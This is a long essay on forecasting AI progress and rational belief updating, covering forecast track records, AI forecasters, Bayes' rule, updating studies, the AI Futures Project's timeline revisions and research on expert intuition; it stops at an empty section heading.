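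It is hard to say which of these cases AI resembles, because few long-range forecasts of AI have reached their target dates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that forecasters of extreme risks get feedback slowly and have few good short-term substitutes for it. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

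A small error in an estimated exponential growth rate produces much larger errors over time. Suppose an ability doubles every four months but a forecaster thinks it doubles every seven. After one year, the true value is about 2.4 times the forecast. After three years it is about 14 times the forecast, and after five years about 86 times. The error looks smaller when measured in dates, because the ability reaches each level in four-sevenths of the predicted time. A milestone expected in four years would arrive after about 27 months, before a three-year project started today could finish.

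The accuracy of an AI forecast seems to depend at least as much on whether the trend changes speed as on how far ahead the forecaster is looking. Cotra's forecast looked too low after two months, and Lifland and his colleagues were surprised in less than three months, but Kokotajlo's 2021 essay got a good deal right over five years.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may soon forecast better than people, and they are already close on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

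Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters rarely updated their answers and worked mostly alone, although teams usually beat individuals. An earlier model's forecasts had also nearly matched the market prices it saw (a correlation of 0.994). *The copier line* reports that of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than the market price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it.

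A system that mostly repeats market prices would be little help with the many questions in AI safety research for which no market exists.

Metaculus runs a contest between AI systems and a current team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

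Rankings in open contests depend on who else takes part. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that a system built by Metaculus on a Claude model came 33rd in one tournament against 1,130 people, and also 33rd against the 54 of them who had answered most of the questions. Specialised systems did better. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that one from the company Preseen came third in the same tournament. De Neufville (2026) found in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August's standings for the next tournament, though he works with Preseen.

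Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions have not done as well on AI progress. Alexander says that the best AI and human forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the early summer of 2026, both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one a few months later.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Safety researchers often want answers to conditional questions, such as what would happen if they or a government took some action. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. The experts who spoke to Alexander think the systems have improved but are still behind top superforecasters.

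Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead people to the wrong decision. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is turning out to be dangerous. A strict safety law has a 60% chance of passing if AI is dangerous, because people will have seen alarming incidents, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The law halves the risk of a serious accident, from 40% to 20% if AI is dangerous and from 4% to 2% if it isn't.

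| | Chance of an accident if the law passes | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 20% | 40% |
| AI isn't dangerous | 2% | 4% |
| Overall | 15% | 10% |

The law makes an accident less likely in both cases, but an accident is more likely in futures where the law passes, because it usually passes when AI is dangerous. An official who read only the bottom row might oppose a law that halves the risk. The conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues want more of are therefore useful for choosing a policy only if they also account for why the policy might be adopted.

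AI systems could make a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast but manageable for a computer. Nobody has shown that this works in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. A good result there would be encouraging, but the real world has many circumstances that forecasters won't have thought to list.

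### What the record means for planning

For people who plan from scenarios, forecasts have been more accurate than critics expected but not accurate enough to set exact deadlines. Suppose someone read AI 2027 in April 2025 and began an 18-month project on detecting sabotage by AIs that do research. They would have finished in October 2026, just before METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. That would have been good timing, even though the forecasters' estimate of the pace ranged from 65% to 90% during 2026. A project that had to finish in a particular month would have been much harder to plan.

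The tournament results also offer some support to people who rely on lasting dynamics, since extending a trend did at least as well as individual judgement. But trends can speed up, and Todd's forecast was too slow partly because he gave the older, slower trend too much weight. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, doubts that superintelligence is close, but concedes that the capability record seems to favour those who expect it over many of their critics. He thinks the best sceptical arguments concern how fast and how far AI will go rather than its direction. The prediction of slow economic change has also held up, though only for a short time, and Sempere's example shows that a prediction of no change can look good just before it fails.

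Experts have often been wrong about dates, which gives some support to planning for many futures. People who plan this way also need to take fast AI progress seriously, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave several of the actual outcomes a probability of less than 10%. A team that ignored every future below that level would have been unprepared for those outcomes.

Triggers also need to be set earlier. In the example of suspicious transcripts, a company that expected the number to double every seven months would start building its checker, which takes six months, at about 110 transcripts a day. If the number actually doubled every four months, it would pass the staff's limit of 200 a day in less than three and a half months, when the checker was little more than half built.

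## How far and how fast beliefs should move

Forecasters who have underestimated AI for several years have to decide how far to change their minds. They will repeat the mistake if they move too little, but overreacting to one odd measurement can send a three-year project in the wrong direction. Once they have judged how strong a piece of evidence is, probability theory determines how much it should shift their beliefs.

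### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, and the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a researcher puts a 20% probability on the claim that AI will automate coding by the end of 2028. She thinks next spring's models have a 60% chance of passing a certain test if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the ratio for a pass is 3. If they pass, her odds triple from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. If they fail, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, and her odds halve to 1:8, a probability of 11%.

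She can also work out today how likely a pass is: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%. Weighting her two possible future beliefs by their chances gives 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, which is 20% again. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, today's probability equals the weighted average of the probabilities they might hold later. If that average were higher, they would already have a reason to raise today's probability.

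If an observation would count against a claim, its absence must count in favour. The AI Futures Project reasoned this way in April 2026 about researchers at AI companies who expected to automate their own work soon. If nobody at those companies had expected automated coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it would happen by then, so the fact that some did was weak evidence that it would.

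People can multiply likelihood ratios together only when the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true. If two such tests each have a ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 9, but ten news stories about one of those tests still have a combined ratio of 3.

### Beliefs that drift in one direction

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to people's worry about AI. He noticed that many people became more worried each time a company released a better model. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but anyone who can already predict that the next model will make them more worried should be more worried now.

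Carlsmith points out that the rule limits how much change a person can expect. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% but thinks there is a 60% chance they will one day put it at 2%, their average future estimate is at least 1.2%, which is inconsistent with their current 1%.

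In April 2023, Carlsmith read a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town and felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But a friend had predicted such simulations months before, and Carlsmith hadn't doubted the prediction, so the paper should have changed his view little. Seeing a thing can make it feel real without adding much evidence. A safety researcher who watches an impressive demonstration could ask how likely she would have thought it the week before. If she would have said 90%, she has little reason to change her plans.

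Some steady drifts are rational, though, because the rule constrains only the average of future beliefs. A likely small move one way can balance an unlikely large move the other way. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that someone steals a leading company's best model. The chance of a theft in the next twelve months is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. After a month without one, the chance of a theft in the remaining eleven months is 43%. At the start, then, the forecaster can expect a 95% chance that her estimate will fall to 43% next month and a 5% chance that it will jump to 100%.

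Beliefs can drift even without a deadline, because people who are probably right should expect most new evidence to agree with them. Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that his monitor works, and a test has a 95% chance of a good result if it works and a 55% chance if it doesn't. There is an 87% chance that the result is good and his confidence rises to 87%, and a 13% chance that it is bad and his confidence falls to 31%.

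Carlsmith describes a case in which people should expect to become more worried even though they think disaster is unlikely. Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 6%. Her estimate will probably rise to 10% when AGI arrives, and then fall if all goes well.

A timeline's median also drifts. The invented timeline from the start gave the milestone a 15% chance of arriving in 2027 and had its median early in 2030. If 2027 passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves to about October 2030. She could have predicted with 85% confidence that the median would move to a later date.

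A long drift towards earlier dates is harder to explain, since the passage of time alone pushes the median later. The AI Futures Project has published Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI, which moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024, 2035 in mid-2024, 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. Either AI surprised him five times or he moved his median too little each time. He attributes his 2021 view to discounting the opinions of people in AI safety, whom he thought biased towards early dates. He attributes the 2022 change partly to having badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks. He no longer remembers exactly why he changed his mind in January 2024.

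One person's history isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Over many questions, a forecaster who updates too slowly will be underconfident, so more than 80% of the events she ends up giving an 80% chance will happen. Checking this requires a long record of resolved questions, which AGI forecasters don't have.

### Comparing movement with what a person has learned

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a test of rational updating that doesn't require knowing what the right belief was. The test is based on the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. It measures the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals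 the expected reduction in uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from p to p′, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The forecaster's expected future probability equals her present one, so p − p′ averages zero. Because she already knows p, the whole expression averages zero too.

If a forecaster's probability for some event goes from 0.30 to 0.15, then to 0.40 and 0.60, her movement is 0.15² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.125. Her uncertainty goes from 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 to 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so the reduction is −0.03, which means she is less certain than when she began.

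Movement and uncertainty reduction have to match only on average, so a mismatch in one case does not necessarily show bad updating. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. Her belief starts at 25%, where her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, her belief drops to zero, and her movement is 1/16. If it is heads, her belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case has a probability of one half, so her average movement is 3/16, equal to her initial uncertainty, although she never moves by exactly that amount.

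The forecaster who started at 0.30 should expect a total movement of 0.21 by the time she knows the answer, and her forecast has moved only 0.125 so far. A single path suggests a fault only if it is extremely jumpy. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational person's total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69, which would take 17 swings between 30% and 70%. They advise using their main statistical test only on collections of forecasts with a total movement of at least 3. At 0.125 each, that would take 24 paths.

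The researchers applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was about 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty, and people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Overreacting to news or forgetting the reasons for an earlier belief can cause this excess movement. Prices in a large sports betting market came close to passing the test after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

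A forecaster can pass the test and still be irrational. If she always moves from 50% to 75%, her movement and uncertainty reduction match, but she is clearly making a mistake because she could have started at 75%.

The test also doesn't work on an expected date unless the forecaster publishes the spread of their distribution along with it. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of changes in an expected value could be rational if the range of possible values is wide enough. The size of a typical change has to match the spread. Moving the expected date by two years is a small adjustment for someone whose timeline runs from next year to the 2070s, but a large one for someone who is sure that AGI will arrive within a particular three-year period.

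### Small steps and accurate forecasts

The tournament that supplied Augenblick and Rabin's data ran until 2015. Pavel Atanasov, a psychologist who worked on it, examined how its best forecasters changed their minds. His study with Witkowski and colleagues, *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), covered 515 people and 481 questions. The average person made one forecast and one update per question, and the typical update was 20 percentage points. People who were already superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at a time.

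The researchers measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. People who made larger updates tended to have worse Brier scores (a correlation of 0.45), while people who updated more often tended to have better ones (−0.32). Those who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.216 for those who made large, infrequent ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better.

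These are correlations, and small updates seem to be mostly a sign of an accurate first forecast. People who made small updates started out more accurate, so they had less to correct. Those who updated often started out no more accurate than others, but they improved as a question went on and read more news.

The organisers randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to an hour of training, which improved accuracy by roughly 8–10%. Trained forecasters also made updates that were 12% smaller and seem to have updated about 15% more often, although the difference in frequency could be chance. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov explains that the training taught people to average conflicting evidence, such as two polls with different leaders, and to ask how often similar events had happened before. The training did not include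 instructions to make smaller updates.

The training caused both smaller updates and better forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller updates account for 29% of the improvement, but that estimate depends on a statistical model because nobody randomised the size of the updates. When they recalculated everyone's forecasts, shrinking each update by 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, and enlarging each update by 20–30% made the forecasts 0.3% better. Forecasters who cut all their updates by a third will therefore probably forecast worse.

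Forecasters in one tournament moved their forecasts too much by Augenblick and Rabin's test and slightly too little by this test. These results can both be true if people update too much on unimportant news and too little on important news. Atanasov and colleagues found that only forecasters who updated in small steps moved about the right amount.

It is less clear how well the finding applies to AI. Most of the questions concerned world politics, where evidence often arrives gradually, although the study period included the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which release a few very informative results. Evidence about AI often arrives in the same way, with months of rumours followed by a new model or a measurement from inside a company.

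### When change itself is fast

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how people judge whether something they are watching has changed. In their experiments, a computer drew balls from an urn with mostly red balls and could switch permanently at any point to an urn with mostly blue ones. Participants saw the colours and judged whether the switch had happened. They knew how different the urns were and how likely a switch was on each draw.

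Suppose the red urn is 60% red, the blue urn is 60% blue, and the chance of a switch is 2% per draw. If the first ball is blue, the odds of a switch are (0.02/0.98) × 1.5, which is a probability of about 3%. If the urns are instead 90% red and 90% blue, and the chance of a switch is 20%, the same blue ball gives odds of (0.20/0.80) × 9, a probability of about 69%. A person who says 30% in both cases has overreacted in the stable system with unclear signals and underreacted in the unstable system with clear ones.

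Massey and Wu found this pattern in all three of their experiments. They call it system neglect, because people focus on the ball and pay too little attention to the system that produced it. In one business example, Xerox moved resources to a new way of making semiconductors in the late 1980s after seeing Japanese firms do so, but the expected shift never came. The bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad in the late 1970s and lost its lead in the American market. These stories illustrate the two errors, but people remember them because of how they ended.

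AI has features of both cases. The field changes quickly, which would lead people to underreact, but many of its signals are noisy, which would lead them to overreact. METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon early in 2026, for example, was very uncertain. The experiments suggest that AI forecasters should consider how often the trend has changed and how reliable a measurement is before they look at the newest result. They don't suggest that forecasters should always change their beliefs more than they are inclined to.

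A simple tracking model, which engineers use to follow moving objects, shows how the two considerations combine. A quantity changes by a random amount between observations, and each observation measures it with some random noise. The best estimate is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)

Here K is the weight on the new observation. If q is the variance of the change divided by the variance of the noise, K settles at the value for which

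K² / (1 − K) = q

K is about 0.10 when the variance of the change is 1% of the variance of the noise, and about 0.62 when the two variances are equal.

Suppose a researcher thinks that time horizons double every seven months, and a new measurement suggests four. Her new estimate is 6.7 months if she gives the measurement a weight of 0.10, and 5.1 months if she gives it 0.62. The higher weight suits a quantity that changes quickly, because old evidence about it goes out of date sooner. After three observations, everything she knew before them still has 74% of the total weight if the quantity changes slowly, but less than 6% if it changes quickly.

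Benjamin Todd mistakenly forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, which amounts to giving the new trend a weight of 0.5. That weight would have been right if the variance of the change had been half the variance of the noise, but it was too low because the trend had shifted more than that.

A researcher can give new evidence a large weight over a year and still update in small steps, as good forecasters do. Suppose q is 1 for observations a year apart, and she switches to monthly observations of the same quality. The variance of the change between observations falls to a twelfth, and K, the weight on each new observation, falls to 0.25, so each step is smaller than the yearly one. But after twelve steps, the evidence from before the year has only 3% of the weight, compared with 38% if she had looked once. Someone who follows a fast-moving field should therefore check often,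 so that her beliefs can change a lot without sudden jumps.

q is hard to know because a surprising result could come from a change in the trend or from a bad measurement, and a few observations rarely show which. The model also assumes that changes come in a steady random stream. If progress is smooth for two years and then suddenly speeds up, a fixed weight will be too high before the change and too low after it.

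### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project's forecasts between April 2025 and November 2026 are a good case for applying these ideas, because the group published its reasons as well as its dates. The group forecasts AGI and two narrower milestones, which need to be kept separate. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers, if it had to choose. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would rather have than the best human researchers working without AI. The medians for AGI and the Automated Coder were as follows.

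| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

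In November 2025 Kokotajlo forecast AGI in 2030, and in August 2026 he forecast automated coding in November 2027. Much of the roughly three-year gap between these dates comes from the different milestones, not a change in his view. The AI Futures Project explained that its website showed forecasts based on Lifland's settings by default, and that several newspapers had mistaken them for Kokotajlo's. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the group's date for autonomous coding as the early 2030s, which was close to Lifland's view but later than Kokotajlo's.

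Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025. Kokotajlo did so because he thought progress was slower than in AI 2027, and Lifland partly because of corrections to the group's model. In December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a model that put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous one had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it had fully automated coding.

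In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts back toward earlier dates, by about a year and a half. METR had improved its measurements, and new models had continued the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

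These changes may count some of the same evidence twice. Opus 4.6 added a new point to the graph, which helped shorten the estimated doubling time, and the same model then led Kokotajlo to lower the requirement. He may have learned something from using it that its test scores didn't show, which would make the last change fair, but the three changes are not three independent pieces of evidence.

The August revision was smaller. Lifland and colleagues had added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo assumed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting full automation in May 2028. If he had used a doubling time of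 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would have been November 2027. Dates like these can move a long way without anyone's view of AI changing dramatically, because a modest change in the estimated doubling time adds up over several doublings.

The close agreement between the three methods struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. Lifland and colleagues admitted that their existing views might have unconsciously biased their assumptions, although they had tried not to look at the results before choosing them. Such a bias would make the agreement weaker evidence than it seemed. They also decided to assume in all their forecasts that AI develops as fast as technology allows. Some of them hadn't assumed this before, so the August dates aren't perfectly comparable with the earlier ones.

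In August, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving before January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's 10% and 90% dates were June 2027 and October 2070. Both medians had moved earlier by roughly half a year since April. That shift is a noticeable part of Kokotajlo's three-year range but a tiny part of Lifland's 43-year range, so a change in a median is hard to judge without the rest of the distribution.

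Lifland had again set his date later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. For AI 2027, the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030, and by August he thought his date had been the better one. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the new model was better tested. Less than three months later, a surprise pointed to an earlier date instead.

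### An observation the model had given less than 4%

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report on Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had implied less than a 4% chance of that speed-up. Kokotajlo had previously put his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2028. Everyone in the group now expected one in 2027, with METR's report as their biggest single reason, and they put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

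Bayes' rule shows why a large move could be reasonable. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the model was roughly right and gave 20% to a rival view in which the speed-up comes sooner. If the observation had a 4% chance under the model and a 40% chance under the rival view, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favor of the rival view. Its odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, which is a probability of about 71%.

The answer depends heavily on how reliable the measurement is, and METR's was quite uncertain. Suppose that, with measurement error, an estimate this high would appear 15% of the time if the model were right and 40% of the time if the rival view were right. The ratio then drops to about 2.7, and the rival view's probability ends up at 40%. Both people have learned a lot, but only one should now consider the rival view more likely than the model.

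Lifland and colleagues made part of the revision by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which is a way of applying Bayes' rule by computer. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth since May was slower than in most of the futures they had kept. The February date was therefore not very reliable, since one additional observation changed it.

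Filtering is only as good as the model that produced the futures. If fewer than 4% match, fewer than 400 out of 10,000 remain, and in those the model's assumptions took unusual values. These futures may describe the world well, or the model may be missing something. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They also made simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one of which gave mid-2028. The extrapolations agree fairly well, though several use information from the same company. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

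Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought much of this change was overdue. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks what people had expected a report from inside Anthropic to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months. By Carlsmith's reasoning, anyone who could have predicted METR's result should have updated before it appeared. Mowshowitz also thinks some people went too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and criticises those who treat full superintelligence that year as the normal expectation.

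He is right that the companies' statements were evidence, but they were weaker than METR's report. A company that wants investors might describe its progress as fast whether or not it is, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. An outside organisation has less reason to exaggerate. It was reasonable to move somewhat after the companies' statements and further after METR's report, as the AI Futures Project roughly did. The model's 4% suggests that the project should have moved more after the companies' statements.

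### Panels that moved very little

Larger groups of forecasters have changed their minds much less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI would affect society by 2040. On its scale, 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. The average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters (counting only the 264 who answered both times), while the public's answers barely changed.

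Some participants changed their answers more than the averages suggest. About 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised theirs and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. More than a quarter of the panel therefore changed their minds considerably, some up and some down, after nine months of the same news.

A small average change may be reasonable. Nine months of progress should affect a forecast for 2040 less than a forecast for next year, since many other things will influence the outcome. The panel also answered before AI's mathematical results of the autumn and METR's November report. But some of its forecasts of AI's abilities went out of date within weeks, and a group that repeatedly makes that error in near-term forecasts has some reason to change its long-term ones too.

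In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and superforecasters spent months discussing their forecasts and trying to persuade one another, yet their estimates of the risk from AI hardly converged. They may have been stubborn, or they may have already heard most of the arguments, in which case hearing them again should have changed little.

Two rational people can see the same evidence, agree on its strength, and still end up with probabilities that are further apart. Suppose one gives an AI catastrophe a 1% probability and the other gives it 10%. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, the first moves to about 5% and the second to about 36%, so the gap grows from 9 percentage points to 31. The ratio between their odds hasn't changed, but someone who measured their disagreement in percentage points would think the evidence had increased it.

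Evidence from the next two years can settle a disagreement about 2100 only if the two sides expect different things to happen in those years. It therefore helps to find events in that period to which they give different probabilities. Suppose one side gives 60% to each of three independent events and the other gives 20%. If all three happen, someone who began undecided between the two sides should favour the first by 27 to 1.

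## When expert intuition works in a fast-changing field

People who forecast AI need likelihood ratios to apply Bayes' rule, and they usually have to estimate these by judgement. An experienced researcher often does this by feel, sensing that a result looks wrong or that an idea won't work, without being able to explain why. That sense may mislead her if AI has changed since she formed it.

Findings on when expert intuition is reliable seem to conflict. Management researchers found that executives in fast-moving industries did well by deciding quickly and, in some studies, by relying on intuition. But psychologists found that intuition works only under conditions that those industries often lack.

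### Fast decisions in the computer industry

In a high-velocity environment, demand, competitors and technology change so quickly and abruptly that information about them is often wrong, missing or out of date. *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments* (Bourgeois and Eisenhardt, 1988) develops hypotheses about such environments from a study of four makers of small computers. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) covers eight firms in the same industry, each with 50 to 500 employees.

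Eisenhardt's team interviewed the top managers of each firm in 1984 and 1985 and reconstructed one or two major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. Four firms took six weeks to four months to decide, while the other four took six to 18 months.

Eisenhardt found that teams that decided quickly often used more information than slow ones, although earlier scholars had assumed that quick deciders save time by considering less information and fewer options. The fast teams used information about the present, tracking orders, cash, stock, engineering milestones and competitors' moves daily or weekly. One of the slow firms spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

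The fast teams also compared several options at once. One firm that needed money negotiated with several possible partners while arranging bank credit and preparing to sell shares. When its first choice withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the second. A slow firm spent nine months on a single product idea and, when that fell through, another five months finding a replacement.

Sales grew at all four fast firms after the study. One slow firm went bankrupt within a year, and another's sales fell by 30%. A third slow firm recovered after replacing its chief executive with someone who decided faster.

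Judge and Miller (1991) found that speed went with better performance only in high-velocity environments. Considering many options at once went with speed everywhere.

This doesn't show that the fast executives relied on intuition, but other researchers have asked about intuition directly. The article *Going with the Gut* discusses a survey by Khatri and Ng (2000) of managers in the American computer, banking and utility industries. Greater use of intuition was associated with better performance in an unstable industry and worse performance in a stable one.

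### Weaknesses of the management studies

Eight firms are too few to separate the effect of speed from everything else that differed between them. Eisenhardt also drew her conclusions from the same firms she used as evidence for them. Suppose four of eight firms succeed, and a researcher examines 20 traits, each unrelated to success and shared by four of the firms. Any one trait has a 2 in 70 chance of matching success perfectly, by belonging to all four successful firms or to none of them. If the traits are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 matches perfectly is 1 − (68/70)²⁰, or about 44%.

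Her measures of performance included each chief executive's own rating of the firm from 0 to 10. Executives who are pleased with their firm may also remember its decisions as quick and sure. She also used sales and profits, but called the evidence for a link between speed and performance "tenuous".

Survivorship bias is a smaller problem here than in most business research, since one of the firms she studied failed. But her study couldn't include firms that had decided quickly and collapsed before 1984. Later researchers found some similar cases. For *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) spent 19 months observing an internet start-up that made decisions faster and faster. Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020) report in *Deciding Fast* that this ended in bankruptcy, and cite another study in which new firms that decided quickly were less likely to survive.

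Shepherd and colleagues studied decisions at 117 British firms and found that the effect of deciding quickly depended heavily on how plentiful resources and opportunities were. They had reasoned that a firm with plenty of both can correct a bad decision, while a single mistake can ruin a firm in a hostile market. The same distinction matters in AI safety. A team can choose experiments quickly because it can run another next week if it picks the wrong one, but a company can't take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them.

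The evidence on intuition is weaker still. Khatri and Ng did not account for how much analysis the same managers did, so some of the benefit they attributed to intuition may have come from analysis. Later studies conflict, though one that did account for analysis also found that intuition went with better performance. In the British interviews, managers described both novices and experts as relying on intuition, so a person's willingness to rely on intuition is weak evidence that their intuition is good.

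### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein has spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works, such as firefighters, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but they agreed on most points.

The economist Herbert Simon viewed intuition as recognition. An expert notices a cue that matches a pattern stored in memory and recalls the answer. This can work only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has learned them through enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

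Klein found that fire commanders usually considered only one course of action. They pictured how it would play out and changed it if they saw a problem. After ten years of fires, they knew what a building looks like before it collapses. Nurses in newborn intensive care could also spot dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. Some of the signs they used were the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse with excellent instincts from an adult ward could have badly misread a newborn's condition.

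A safety researcher who moves from one generation of AI to the next may be in that nurse's position. Harmless-looking written reasoning was better evidence about older models than it is about models that can solve hard problems without writing anything down.

An environment can be regular even when chance strongly affects outcomes. Poker players lose many hands they play well, but good bets pay off often enough for them to learn. At the other extreme, Kahneman and Klein call long-range political forecasting impossible, because Tetlock's experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. That conclusion may be too strong for things that change slowly, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, which specialists forecast better than generalists.

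People can't tell good intuition from bad by how sure they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed his predictions were almost worthless, but the feeling didn't go away. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often comes from how coherent a story is, which depends little on how good the evidence is.

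Simple formulas often do better than expert judgement where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with professionals' judgement. The formulas were more accurate in 63, the professionals in eight, and neither was clearly better in 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from treating the same evidence the same way every time. A foundation that screens hundreds of grant applications could get the same consistency by scoring each on a few fixed questions. It would have to check the questions often, because conditions change in ways that a person can notice but a fixed formula doesn't account for.

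### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

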